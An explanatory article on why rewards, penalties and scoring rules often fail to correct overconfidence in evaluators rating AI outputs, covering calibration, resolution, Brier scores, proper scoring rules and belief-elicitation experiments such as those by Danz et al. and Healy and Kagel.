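# Why Accuracy Incentives Often Fail to Restore Calibrated Confidence

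## Calibration, resolution and what an incentive could change

An evaluator, meaning a person who judges an AI system's outputs, marks ten of a model's answers correct or incorrect and writes "90% sure" beside each verdict. A colleague checks the verdicts against the answer key and finds that seven are right. Psychologists have found similar gaps between confidence and accuracy in many kinds of judgment. A common proposal for closing them is an accuracy incentive, which is a reward, a penalty or a demand for justification that depends on the accuracy of the answer or of the stated confidence. Whether an incentive helps depends a good deal on why the evaluator wrote 90%.

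Her "90%" is a confidence judgment, a stated probability that her own answer (here, her verdict on the model's text) is right. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match the share of answers that turn out right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds that share, which in her case is 20 percentage points. Calibration and overconfidence apply to batches of answers, so no single verdict could show that 90% was the wrong number.

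Resolution, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. She has none, because she gave her three wrong answers the same confidence as her seven right ones. A person can have good calibration without good resolution, or the reverse. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, describe someone who expects to get 75% of a memory test right and does, but is mistaken about which items. That person has good calibration and poor resolution. They also describe someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct response and 60% on every wrong one, and so has perfect resolution but poor calibration. Poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out, while a score with zero sensitivity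 contains no information.

Calibration and resolution both matter for abstention, which is declining to answer, rate or report where the task allows it. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, in *Metacognition*, give the example of a student deciding which answers to hand in on a test that penalises errors but not blanks. Suppose the evaluator gains one point for a right verdict, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing for a skip, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. She believes she is right 90% of the time, so she answers all ten items, gets seven right and finishes on minus two. If she had been well calibrated, she would have known that she was right only 70% of the time, skipped everything and scored zero. Good resolution would have let her skip just the three wrong verdicts and score seven.

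### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Each of the evaluator's seven right verdicts contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of her three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, so her average over ten verdicts is 0.25. She would also have scored 0.25 by writing 50% beside every verdict.

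To see where the 0.25 comes from, group the N answers by stated confidence. In group k there are n_k answers with stated confidence f_k, of which a share o_k are right; the overall share of right answers is ō. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term measures miscalibration. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value means poor calibration. The second term, which is subtracted, is resolution, and it is large when the groups differ in how often they are right. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall share of right answers. The evaluator has a single group, with f = 0.9 and o = ō = 0.7, so her score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25.

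The same seven right verdicts out of ten can come with very different confidence:

| What she writes | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% on five (all right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 100% on the seven right, 60% on the three wrong | 0.108 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.108 |

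The bottom row has the best score, although her average confidence is 88% and she is still overconfident by 18 points. Miscalibration is also easier to correct from outside than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration after the fact but cannot do the same for resolution. An employer who knows that this evaluator is right 70% of the time when she says 90% can read her 90% as 70%, provided the habit is stable. But if she gives the same number for all ten verdicts, nobody can tell from the numbers which three were wrong. If an incentive could improve only one of the two, resolution would usually be the better choice.

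An evaluator can change the uncertainty term because she makes the verdicts that her confidence is about. Zhu and Ebert treat the term as unrelated to forecast quality, which is true of weather because forecasters do not affect whether it rains. If an evaluator works harder and gets nine verdicts in ten right instead of seven, but still reports 90% confidence in each, the uncertainty term falls from 0.21 to 0.09. Her miscalibration disappears and her Brier score drops to 0.09, although she is no better at telling which of her verdicts are wrong. An improved score under an incentive may therefore reflect better answers without better self-knowledge.

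Researchers use several other measures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into confidence bands and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each, ignoring its direction. For resolution, many psychologists use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. It estimates how good a person would have to be at the task to produce the observed confidence ratings, and dividing it by actual task performance (d′) gives a ratio meant to remove the effect of skill. This ratio is needed because, as Pournaghdali and colleagues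 explain, people who perform near chance cannot have confidence that tracks their accuracy, however good their self-monitoring. The correction is imperfect, because a general tendency to give high or low ratings can still affect the ratio.

### Confidence as an inference from cues

Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, defines metacognition as the mechanisms that let people form beliefs about their other mental operations. Confidence in an answer is one such belief. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, conclude that most of the evidence favours the view that people infer how well they know something from whatever cues are at hand, over the direct-access account, in which they look at the strength of a memory and report what they find. In the best-known version of the inference view, which the psychologist Asher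 Koriat proposed in 1997, the cues include features of the material, the conditions of study and the experience of working on the item.

Fluency, the felt ease of a task, is the cue that researchers have studied most. It is usually a decent guide, since people do tend to remember word pairs they find easy to memorise, such as SOCK and FOOT. But ease has causes other than knowledge. Larger print raises people's predictions of what they will remember but barely changes what they do remember. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment by Topolinski and Reber in which a proposed solution appeared after either a short or a longer delay. People judged the faster solutions correct more often, whether or not they were. Familiarity has a similar effect. A question about "Swan Lake" produces a stronger feeling of knowing the answer than one about "The Legend of Joseph", before anyone has retrieved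 anything. People even rate pronounceable anagrams as more solvable, although these are often harder to solve.

The polish of the text is the obvious cue for someone judging a model's output. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, having seen only the question and the model's explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey useful information that was available in the models. The participants were mostly not experts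 in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long superseded, but it is readers who are susceptible to polished text, and newer models write at least as fluently. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

A monetary reward might change the evaluator's number if she wrote 90% carelessly or to look competent. But if she wrote it because the text read well and she felt 90% sure, she has already reported what she believes, so the reward may not fix her overconfidence.

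### From the reward to the number

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, though responses often became less scattered. They explain this by borrowing from the economics of production. Effort is labour, and pay can buy more of it. Skill, know-how and experience are "cognitive capital", which people mostly bring with them and cannot acquire in an hour. The task determines what mix of the two produces a good result. Extra effort therefore helps only when the person has the skills to use it and the task leaves room to improve. Camerer and Hogarth did not sample their studies systematically, and invited readers to treat the review as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures". Their framework is still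 a good way to think about where incentives can fail, and it applies to demands for justification as much as to cash.

An incentive can change an evaluator's behaviour only if she notices the reward and understands what earns it. A month-end bonus based on a score she never sees will seem to her like salary that varies unpredictably. Explaining the reward is also a form of instruction, which complicates the evidence. Wright and Aboul-Ezz (1988) paid some students by a scoring rule and told only those students about the rule, so their smaller errors might be due as much to the explanation as to the money. Camerer and Hogarth observed that introducing performance pay changed behaviour more often than multiplying an existing payment.

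She must then try harder, but she may have been trying already. People who volunteer for experiments often like the task, and plenty of professionals care about being right. A subtler problem appears in a model Fiedler and colleagues describe, in which people work on an item until they feel they know it well enough to meet a target. Motivation raises the target, but people still judge their progress from the same cues. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure rather than 90% rereads the fluent answer, finds it more familiar, feels surer and stops.

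More effort also helps only when it turns up relevant information. There is little left to find on an easy item, and rereading a very hard one cannot supply missing knowledge of chemistry or law. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overrode a model's multiple-choice answer were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Effort can also hurt when it draws people away from a simple method that works. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which students could use a formula that was right 70% of the time. Students with money at stake were more likely to abandon the formula and did slightly worse.

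Good calibration requires knowing one's own hit rate. If nobody tells the evaluator that three of her verdicts were wrong, concentrating harder won't reveal that she is right only 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. Camerer and Hogarth found it hard to imagine incentives having much effect without feedback on earlier decisions. They also warned that laboratory experiments hold skill more or less fixed. Over months in a job, a person with something to gain might take a course, ask for advice or practise, so short experiments may understate what incentives can do.

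Suppose she now privately believes 70%. She may still report a different number. Fleming separates private confidence from the confidence people express in public, and notes that someone who wants to sway a group may gain by overstating their confidence. An evaluator may do the same if she suspects that hesitant reviewers get less work. Money seems well suited to fixing this kind of fault. When Camerer and Hogarth looked at tasks with no right answer, real stakes tended to push people away from flattering or agreeable responses. In a study of everyday products, 31% of people said they would buy and 9% did.

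Finally, the incentive has to reward honest reports. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, people maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Other payment schemes that look fair, including some in which payment changes linearly with stated confidence, can make 100% the most profitable report for someone who believes 70%. Even a proper rule may give people very little reason to report accurately. Suppose the evaluator earned one dollar per verdict minus the squared error, and believed 70%. She would average 79 cents by reporting 70% and 75 cents by reporting 90%, and she might reasonably decide that the four-cent difference is not worth much thought.

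### Paying for right answers and paying for accurate confidence

An employer who pays the evaluator for each right verdict gives her a reason to work on the verdicts but no reason to revise her stated confidence of 90%. Her overconfidence may still shrink if her accuracy rises towards 90%. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) cites two studies of real exams in which students with money at stake predicted their marks better because their marks went up.

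Paying only for accurate confidence creates the opposite problem, because a person can make a prediction come true by controlling the outcome. Bröder and colleagues imagine someone who will be paid for predicting which words from a list they will later recall. This person rehearses only the first six words, states 100% for those and 0% for the rest, and earns the maximum. An evaluator could similarly enter a verdict she knows is wrong and mark it 0% sure, which would earn a perfect Brier score even though the verdict is useless. To avoid this problem in their own experiments, Bröder and colleagues paid separately for recall and accurate predictions. They set the rates so that, after the first word, recalling one more always earned more than the prediction about it could win or lose.

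## What scoring rules reward and how people respond to them

An employer can pay an evaluator for honest confidence by turning the Brier score into money. Under the quadratic scoring rule, she starts with $1 for each verdict and loses the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome. A report of q therefore earns her 1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. If she privately believes that she is right with probability p, her expected payment is:

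p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Once she has settled on a verdict, she can affect only the (q − p)² term of her expected penalty. This term is zero when she writes what she believes and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimizes her expected penalty whatever her belief is, which makes the rule proper.

The p in the formula is her belief, which may be badly wrong. If she feels 90% sure, she expects to earn the most by writing 90%, an average of 91 cents a verdict. If she is right only 70% of the time, she will average 75 cents. The rule gives her an incentive to report her overconfident belief truthfully. It could help her correct that belief only if she noticed she was earning 16 cents less per verdict than she expected and worked out why.

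### How little a wrong number costs

Even as a reward for honesty, the quadratic rule is weak, because the expected loss depends on the square of the gap between the reported and true probabilities, which is tiny when the gap is small. With a true probability of 0.7 and a maximum payment of $1, writing 0.9 costs four cents on average, writing 0.8 costs one cent and writing 0.75 costs a quarter of a cent. Raising the maximum to $10 raises the four-cent loss to 40 cents, which is still only about 5% of the expected payment for an honest report.

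Single payments are also a poor guide to the best report. If she reports 70% confidence, she earns 91 cents for a right verdict and 51 cents for a wrong one. If she reports 90%, she earns 99 cents or 19 cents. Exaggerating therefore earns her 8 cents more on seven verdicts in ten and 32 cents less on the other three, an average loss of 4 cents per verdict. But someone who learns from one payment at a time will usually see exaggeration earn more.

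Other smooth proper rules have much the same weakness, because the expected payment curve is flat at its peak, where the report is truthful. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, plus a constant to keep payments positive. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score before the constant is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p, so this rule is proper too. Unlike the quadratic rule, it has no upper limit on the penalty for a near-certain report that turns out wrong. A person who writes 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so in practice an employer has to limit how extreme reports can be.

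Suppose the employer uses a logarithmic rule, accepts anything from 1% to 99%, and scales payments from nothing to $1. Someone who believes 90% and writes 99% loses about 3.1 cents in expected payment, compared with 0.8 cents under the quadratic rule. Someone who believes 50% and writes 59% loses less than 0.4 cents, compared with 0.8. So the logarithmic rule is the better choice if false certainty is the main worry. It does no better than the quadratic rule for the evaluator who believes 70% and writes 90%, who loses 3.3 cents rather than 4.

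A linear rule is steeper and easier to explain, but it rewards extreme reports over honest ones. Suppose the stake is 5 cents. A report of 100% wins 5 cents if the answer is right and loses 5 cents if it is wrong, a report of 50% wins and loses nothing, and the amounts in between rise in proportion. If the true probability is 0.6, a report of 60% wins or loses one cent and earns 0.2 cents on average, while a report of 100% earns 1.0 cent on average. To maximize average earnings, people should report 100% whenever they think an answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% whenever they think it is more likely wrong. The rule can still look fair, because a bolder claim puts more at risk. At least one memory experiment on confidence has used such a rule.

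### Risk aversion and prizes

The quadratic rule is proper only for people who care only about their average earnings. A risk-averse person will give up some average income to narrow the gap between good and bad outcomes, and under this rule she can do so by moving her report towards 50%, where she earns 75 cents whatever happens. Suppose her satisfaction rises with the square root of each payment. If she is 90% confident, her best report is about 83%, which pays her 97 or 31 cents instead of 99 or 19.

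Incentives can reduce measured overconfidence without changing how confident people are. Suppose a scoring rule leads someone to report 83% confidence in her answers when she still feels 90% confident. If she is right 70% of the time, her measured overconfidence falls from 20 points to 13.

Risk aversion does not necessarily make people less willing to gather information. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a forecaster starts with even odds on whether a project will succeed and can buy an assessment that is right three times in four. The forecaster earns one unit for assigning more than a 50% chance to the outcome that occurs. A risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 0.25 units for the assessment, and the risk-averse forecaster would pay up to 0.263. Forecasters have no reason to distort their reports under such a rule, but the employer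 learns only which outcome they think is more likely.

Economists now tend to pay people in chances of winning a prize, in order to get an exact probability from them whatever their taste for risk. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, described the version that many experimenters have adopted, although *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Smith. The participant states the probability of an event, and the experimenter computes her squared error once the outcome is known. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the prize if her error is smaller than that number. If she stated 90% and the event happened, her error is 0.01 and she has a 99% chance of the prize. If it didn't happen, her error is 0.81 and her chance is 19%.

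Each cent under the quadratic rule becomes a percentage point in her chance of winning the prize. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so there is no safe middling payment to prefer, and she should want the largest overall chance of winning. The same algebra as before shows that reporting her true belief gives her that chance. This assumes she can combine her probability of being right with her chances of winning if she is right and if she is wrong. Exaggerating her confidence by 20 points still lowers her overall chance of winning by only four percentage points.

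The matching-probability method offers the same kind of prize but uses a different calculation. The evaluator again states a probability, say 70%, and the computer draws a number x between 0 and 100. If x is 70 or lower, she wins the prize if her verdict is right. If x is higher, she instead enters a lottery that gives her an x% chance of the prize. Her report thus marks the point above which she would rather have the lottery than bet on her verdict. If she believes 70% but writes 90%, then whenever x falls between 70 and 90 she gets a 70% bet instead of a lottery with a chance of winning that is ten points higher on average. This happens a fifth of the time, so exaggerating lowers her overall chance of winning by two percentage points, half as much as under the binarized rule.

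Experimenters often present the method as a price list with a hundred rows, each offering a choice between the bet and a lottery. Healy and Kagel prove in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that the list needs weaker assumptions than the binarized rule. People only have to pick the option they prefer in each row, without combining the two kinds of uncertainty into one number.

### Asking people for a probability they already know

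Testing whether scoring rules produce honest reports is hard, because the experimenter has to know what people really believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling participants the correct starting probability. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance, such as 8 in 10, that the computer had picked the red one. They first stated the probability that the picked urn was red, then revised their guesses after seeing balls from it. The binarized rule determined their chance of winning $8, and the experimenters told them that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning.

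Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they knew about the payments. One group read how the computer would determine the prize, saw the chances of winning change as they moved a slider, and got feedback on those chances after every round. Another group saw no numbers about the payments.

The students who saw the numbers misstated the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. Only 15% of the informed group got all ten right, compared with half of the uninformed group. The average false report was off by about 17 points. When the stated chance was not 50%, the gap was wider, with the informed group misstating it 52.8% of the time and the uninformed group 20.3%.

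The payments themselves suggest why. The first three columns below follow the paper, and the last gives the overall chance of winning when red has an 80% probability:

| Report for red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
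| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who reports 70% instead of the true 80% lowers the chance of winning the $8 by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. This looks like an improvement to anyone who doesn't weight the two outcomes by their likelihood, and with the correct weights the overall loss is only one point. One student explained that "sticking to a 50–50 chance" would win the $8 three times in four whichever urn it was. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports in the informed group fell between the true figure and 50%, compared with 5.8% in the uninformed group. Risk aversion does not seem to be responsible, because the binarized rule should make it irrelevant and the students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

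Danz and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misreporting. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report removed the pull towards 50%, but students who had it still misreported 32.5% of the time. A short verbal account, without figures, of how the computer would settle the prize did little harm, and students who received it misreported 24.5% of the time.

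They also ran a group that started without payoff figures but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. They interpret this as the same centre bias emerging gradually, but in the last two rounds 27.5% of the group's reports on off-centre chances had moved towards the nearer extreme, 0 or 100%, and only 8.7% towards the centre. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern of single payments, which exaggeration raises more often than it lowers.

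To test whether the problem was having to state a probability rather than the payments themselves, the researchers removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same winning chances as in the table. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. At 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the even split, and a fifth chose one further from it. Nobody had told them that one pair was best, and choosing the neighbouring pair lowered their chance of winning the $8 prize by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents on average. The results are therefore weak evidence of costly mistakes, but good evidence that the payments do not steer people very firmly towards the truth.

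The same distortion appeared when people judged themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which students added two-digit numbers and then guessed their rank in a group of four. They replaced the guess with a question about the chance of having finished in each place, and paid for the answers by the binarized rule. Among students who saw no payoff figures, men put their chance of winning about 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, mainly because the men's reports were closer to the middle. A researcher with only the second group's data would have concluded that men were no more confident than women. An employer could similarly conclude that a bonus scheme had corrected its evaluators' overconfidence when it had only changed what they reported.

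Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in the working paper *Belief Elicitation*, attributed the centre bias to a biased perception of the incentives. The 2022 version allows that some people may understand the payments but prefer to hedge. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias by reanalysing the original data, so their report checks the statistics but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with a planned sample of 140 but ended up with eight participants.

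Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review of such tests, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The original quadratic rule seems to share the problem. When the Pittsburgh group tested it in 2022, payoff figures again increased false reports, particularly away from 50%, with rates of 39.2% and 25.6%.

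### A conflicting result from Ohio State

Healy and Kagel doubted that people were deliberately gaming the payments. To check, they had students at Ohio State University answer questions alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number over text chat, and the transcripts showed what the partners thought the answer was and whether they then reported something else. There were 122 students under the binarized rule, 122 under the price list, and another 63 who saw no payoff figures.

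Few people misreported the easy answers. On a question with an obvious answer of 60%, 96.6% of individuals answered correctly under the binarized rule, 91.7% with the price list, and 92.1% without payoff figures. On a fair coin toss, 84.8% were right under the binarized rule, compared with 93.7% without the figures. The 61 pairs under the binarized rule gave 671 answers, and the coders found only eight that departed from the pair's stated belief. One of those pairs was leaning towards 90% on a question about the capital of Australia, but switched after noticing that 100 "gets the higher probability" on the screen. Pairs mostly played with the payoff display when they had no idea of the answer. On hard questions, which required people to update a probability after seeing one or two marbles, most answers were wrong under every method, and the transcripts suggested that people were confused.

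Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen is part of the explanation. It had a slider, which makes exact answers harder, while participants in Healy and Kagel's own study typed in a number. The Pittsburgh screen also showed the true probability in small type beside payoff figures that kept changing. Healy and Kagel then ran an online version with about 100 people in each of five groups and found that the results were sensitive to the interface. They do not call this a failed replication, since the participants, illustrations and payment scale also differed. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) gives another reason to suspect the screen. He found that an uninformative default created by the question's design shifts people's reports in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official surveys of inflation expectations.

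The most surprising part of the Ohio State study is its test of a rule that rewards lying. Healy and Kagel gave 60 people a linear rule, again with an $8 prize, and did not tell them the best strategy. Someone who believed the probability was 60% had a 52% chance of winning if they reported it honestly and a 60% chance if they reported 100%. About 90% of individuals still wrote 60% on the easy question. Of the six who wrote something else, only two wrote 100%. In the chats, one participant who had evidently worked out that 100% was best still agreed to a partner's 30% on the first question. Another talked a partner out of 60% by referring to the screen.

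Healy and Kagel conclude that people are not very sensitive to the incentives in scoring rules and seem to dislike lying. If so, an improper rule may do little damage in a single session. But a rater who works under one for months has much more time to notice which reports earn more, and can also learn this from colleagues.

Despite their differences, the two groups give similar practical advice. Danz and colleagues got their most accurate reports by telling people that honesty would maximise their chances and leaving out the figures, although they found it "jarring" to recommend incentives that nobody can see. A verbal description of the mechanism produced almost equally accurate reports. Healy and Kagel would use the price list, explain it in the instructions, keep the details off the decision screen and tell people that the truth maximises their expected earnings. Both approaches must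 still pay people under a proper scoring rule, because under a linear rule the truth would not maximise expected earnings.

### Proper rules compared with simpler ones

Proper rules did fairly well in earlier experiments. According to Danz and colleagues, three studies between 1989 and 2014 found that proper rules outperformed improper ones, and three more between 2010 and 2015 found that paying for beliefs outperformed simply asking. Healy and Kagel say that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and to include more default responses such as 50%. Hossain and Okui found that people's predictions were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one. Everyone in their experiment had used both rules, so the contrast may have affected their answers. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each person only one rule and got the same result.

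The evidence is mixed, though. In Healy and Kagel's list of past comparisons, one study found the quadratic rule better than no payment and another found no difference. One found that it beat a version of the matching-probability method, while Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud found the reverse. Their study deserves extra weight here because it compared the rules on people's confidence in their own answers, which is what an evaluator has to report, while most of the others used urns, dice or the behaviour of other players.

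The strongest evidence for simply asking people what they believe comes from *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon. They gave online participants known probabilities and compared the binarized rule, a version of the matching-probability method and unpaid introspection. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, participants took longer with both paid methods and found them harder, and neither method improved average accuracy. Both produced larger errors than introspection, more systematically so under the binarized rule. Participants who were good with numbers made fewer errors with the matching method, but not with the binarized rule.

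These findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. A study that compares a proper scoring rule with no payment measures the combined effect of everything that comes with payment, including the sense that the answers matter. People may take more care because they can earn money, yet get nothing useful from the exact payoffs, which is roughly what the Pittsburgh results imply. Researchers also used different measures of success. Under some of the older ones, a method counted as better if its answers were more consistent with people's later choices, which does not establish that the answers were closer to the truth.

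Extra care can also achieve little when people already know the probability, because an unpaid participant can copy "8 in 10" from the screen as easily as a paid one. The online comparison is therefore good evidence that complicated rules can interfere with an easy report, but we can't infer much from it about an evaluator who has to work out how sure she is.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less than an exact probability. An experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay if it happens, or ask only whether the person's belief is above a threshold that matters for the decision. With a few widely spaced options, choosing the wrong one visibly costs more. They also wonder whether people have exact probabilities in mind at all. If the evaluator's belief is something like "pretty sure", a rule that rewards the distinction between 83% and 87% requires information she doesn't have.

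### The preference for betting on oneself

All of these methods assume that a prize is worth the same however it is won. But psychologists have long found that people prefer a bet on their own performance to a lottery with the same odds. In experiments by Heath and Tversky, people stated how likely their quiz answers were to be right, then chose between betting on an answer and betting on a lottery with that probability. They favoured their own answers in subjects they knew well. Owens, Grossman and Fackler found that people bet on their own answer rather than a stranger's in 65% of choices, although their stated beliefs justified doing so in only 56%.

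Under the matching-probability method, this preference inflates reports, because a higher number makes the prize more likely to depend on one's own answer. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) measured the effect with 610 people in Amsterdam and Munich. Participants first tried to reproduce strings of numbers flashed on a screen. They then saw sample questions from a logic quiz and stated their chance of scoring in the top half before taking the quiz. One group faced the standard method, which in effect let them choose between betting on their quiz result and entering a lottery. Instead of the lottery, the other group had a bet on their own performance in the number task, adjusted to offer the same odds. People in that group were betting on themselves either way, so they had no reason to inflate their reports.

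The first group reported an average chance of 64.2% and the second 54.5%. Since half of all people finish in the top half, the average should have been 50%. Benoît and colleagues conclude that the standard method led people to report figures about 18% above their real beliefs, so someone who believed their chance was 60% would have reported about 71%. At least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence was deliberate overstatement.

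The exact share depends on their model, which assumes that people enjoy winning through the number task as much as through the quiz. They might not, because they had already finished the number task and knew how they had done. The researchers also left out the 12% of participants who did worst at the number task, because they could not match the odds for them. The raw difference of nearly ten points between the groups does not depend on the model, though the second group's method was arguably harder to follow.

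Paid reports are an unreliable measure of overconfidence because the payment method can give people a reason to overstate their confidence. Changing the method can reduce this overstatement. A person who knows that her chance of being right is 60% but reports 71% because of how she is paid needs a payment method that removes that incentive, not better self-knowledge.

The binarized rule has the same flaw, though less obviously. When someone reports a probability above 50%, the prize depends on whether they succeeded for some range of random draws, and a higher report widens that range. In Benoît and colleagues' model, a preference for betting on oneself inflates such reports by the same proportion as under the matching method. The pull towards the centre lowers them, so someone who is 80% sure has reasons to report both more and less than 80%. An average that looks well calibrated could result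 from the two effects happening to cancel.

When people report confidence below 50%, the binarized rule rewards them for having failed. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people disliked betting on their own poor performance, even when the failure was unintentional. An evaluator who thinks her verdict is probably wrong may therefore be reluctant to say so, even though the rule would reward her for it.

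## Experiments that raise the stakes

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler noted that his colleagues often dismissed experiments on faulty judgment by saying that people would judge correctly if the stakes were large enough. He replied that this was an empirical question. Larger rewards might improve people's judgments or their estimates of how many of those judgments are right, but most of the evidence concerns the judgments themselves.

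### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran their experiment in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover bonuses worth more than a month's income. Each of the 1,236 participants, all university students, worked on two of four kinds of problem. The first kind came with no bonus and no mention of one. Before the second, students saw on screen that a correct answer would earn a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), which is normal laboratory pay, or 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings. Each kind had two questions, and a random draw decided which one counted for the bonus.

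The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to the small or the large bonus, so the comparison between the two bonuses is sound. The unpaid questions always came first, so differences between the unpaid and paid questions could also reflect practice or fatigue.

All the problems had a correct answer and a well-known trap. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

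In one base-rate problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Each student who got this kind of problem saw one version with percentages and one with counts and a diagram.

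In the Wason selection task, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Students had to turn over only the cards that could test the claim that every card with an even number is green on the back. The right choices are 8 and brown. Many people turn over green, which cannot disprove the claim. A more familiar version has the same logic but asks which of four drinkers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

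The fourth kind of problem tested anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether the student saw a number near 20 or one near 80. The student then judged whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to reach Jupiter, was above or below that number, and estimated the quantity.

| Problem | Correct, no bonus | Correct, $1.30 | Correct, $130 | Extra time at $130 over $1.30 |
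|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, in counts | 25% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Students offered the large bonus tried harder, spending about 40% longer on the questions than students offered the small one, who took no longer than they had without pay. Yet the large bonus produced a statistically significant improvement over the small one only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring task, each extra point in the irrelevant number raised the average estimate by about half a point at every level of pay, even though students with the large bonus spent 24% longer thinking.

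The sample was large enough for Enke and colleagues to rule out gains of more than 4 percentage points on the percentage version of the base-rate problem and more than 3 on the abstract card task. The results for the easier versions are less certain. When the base-rate problem used counts, the true gain could be as large as 18 points, so money may have helped there too.

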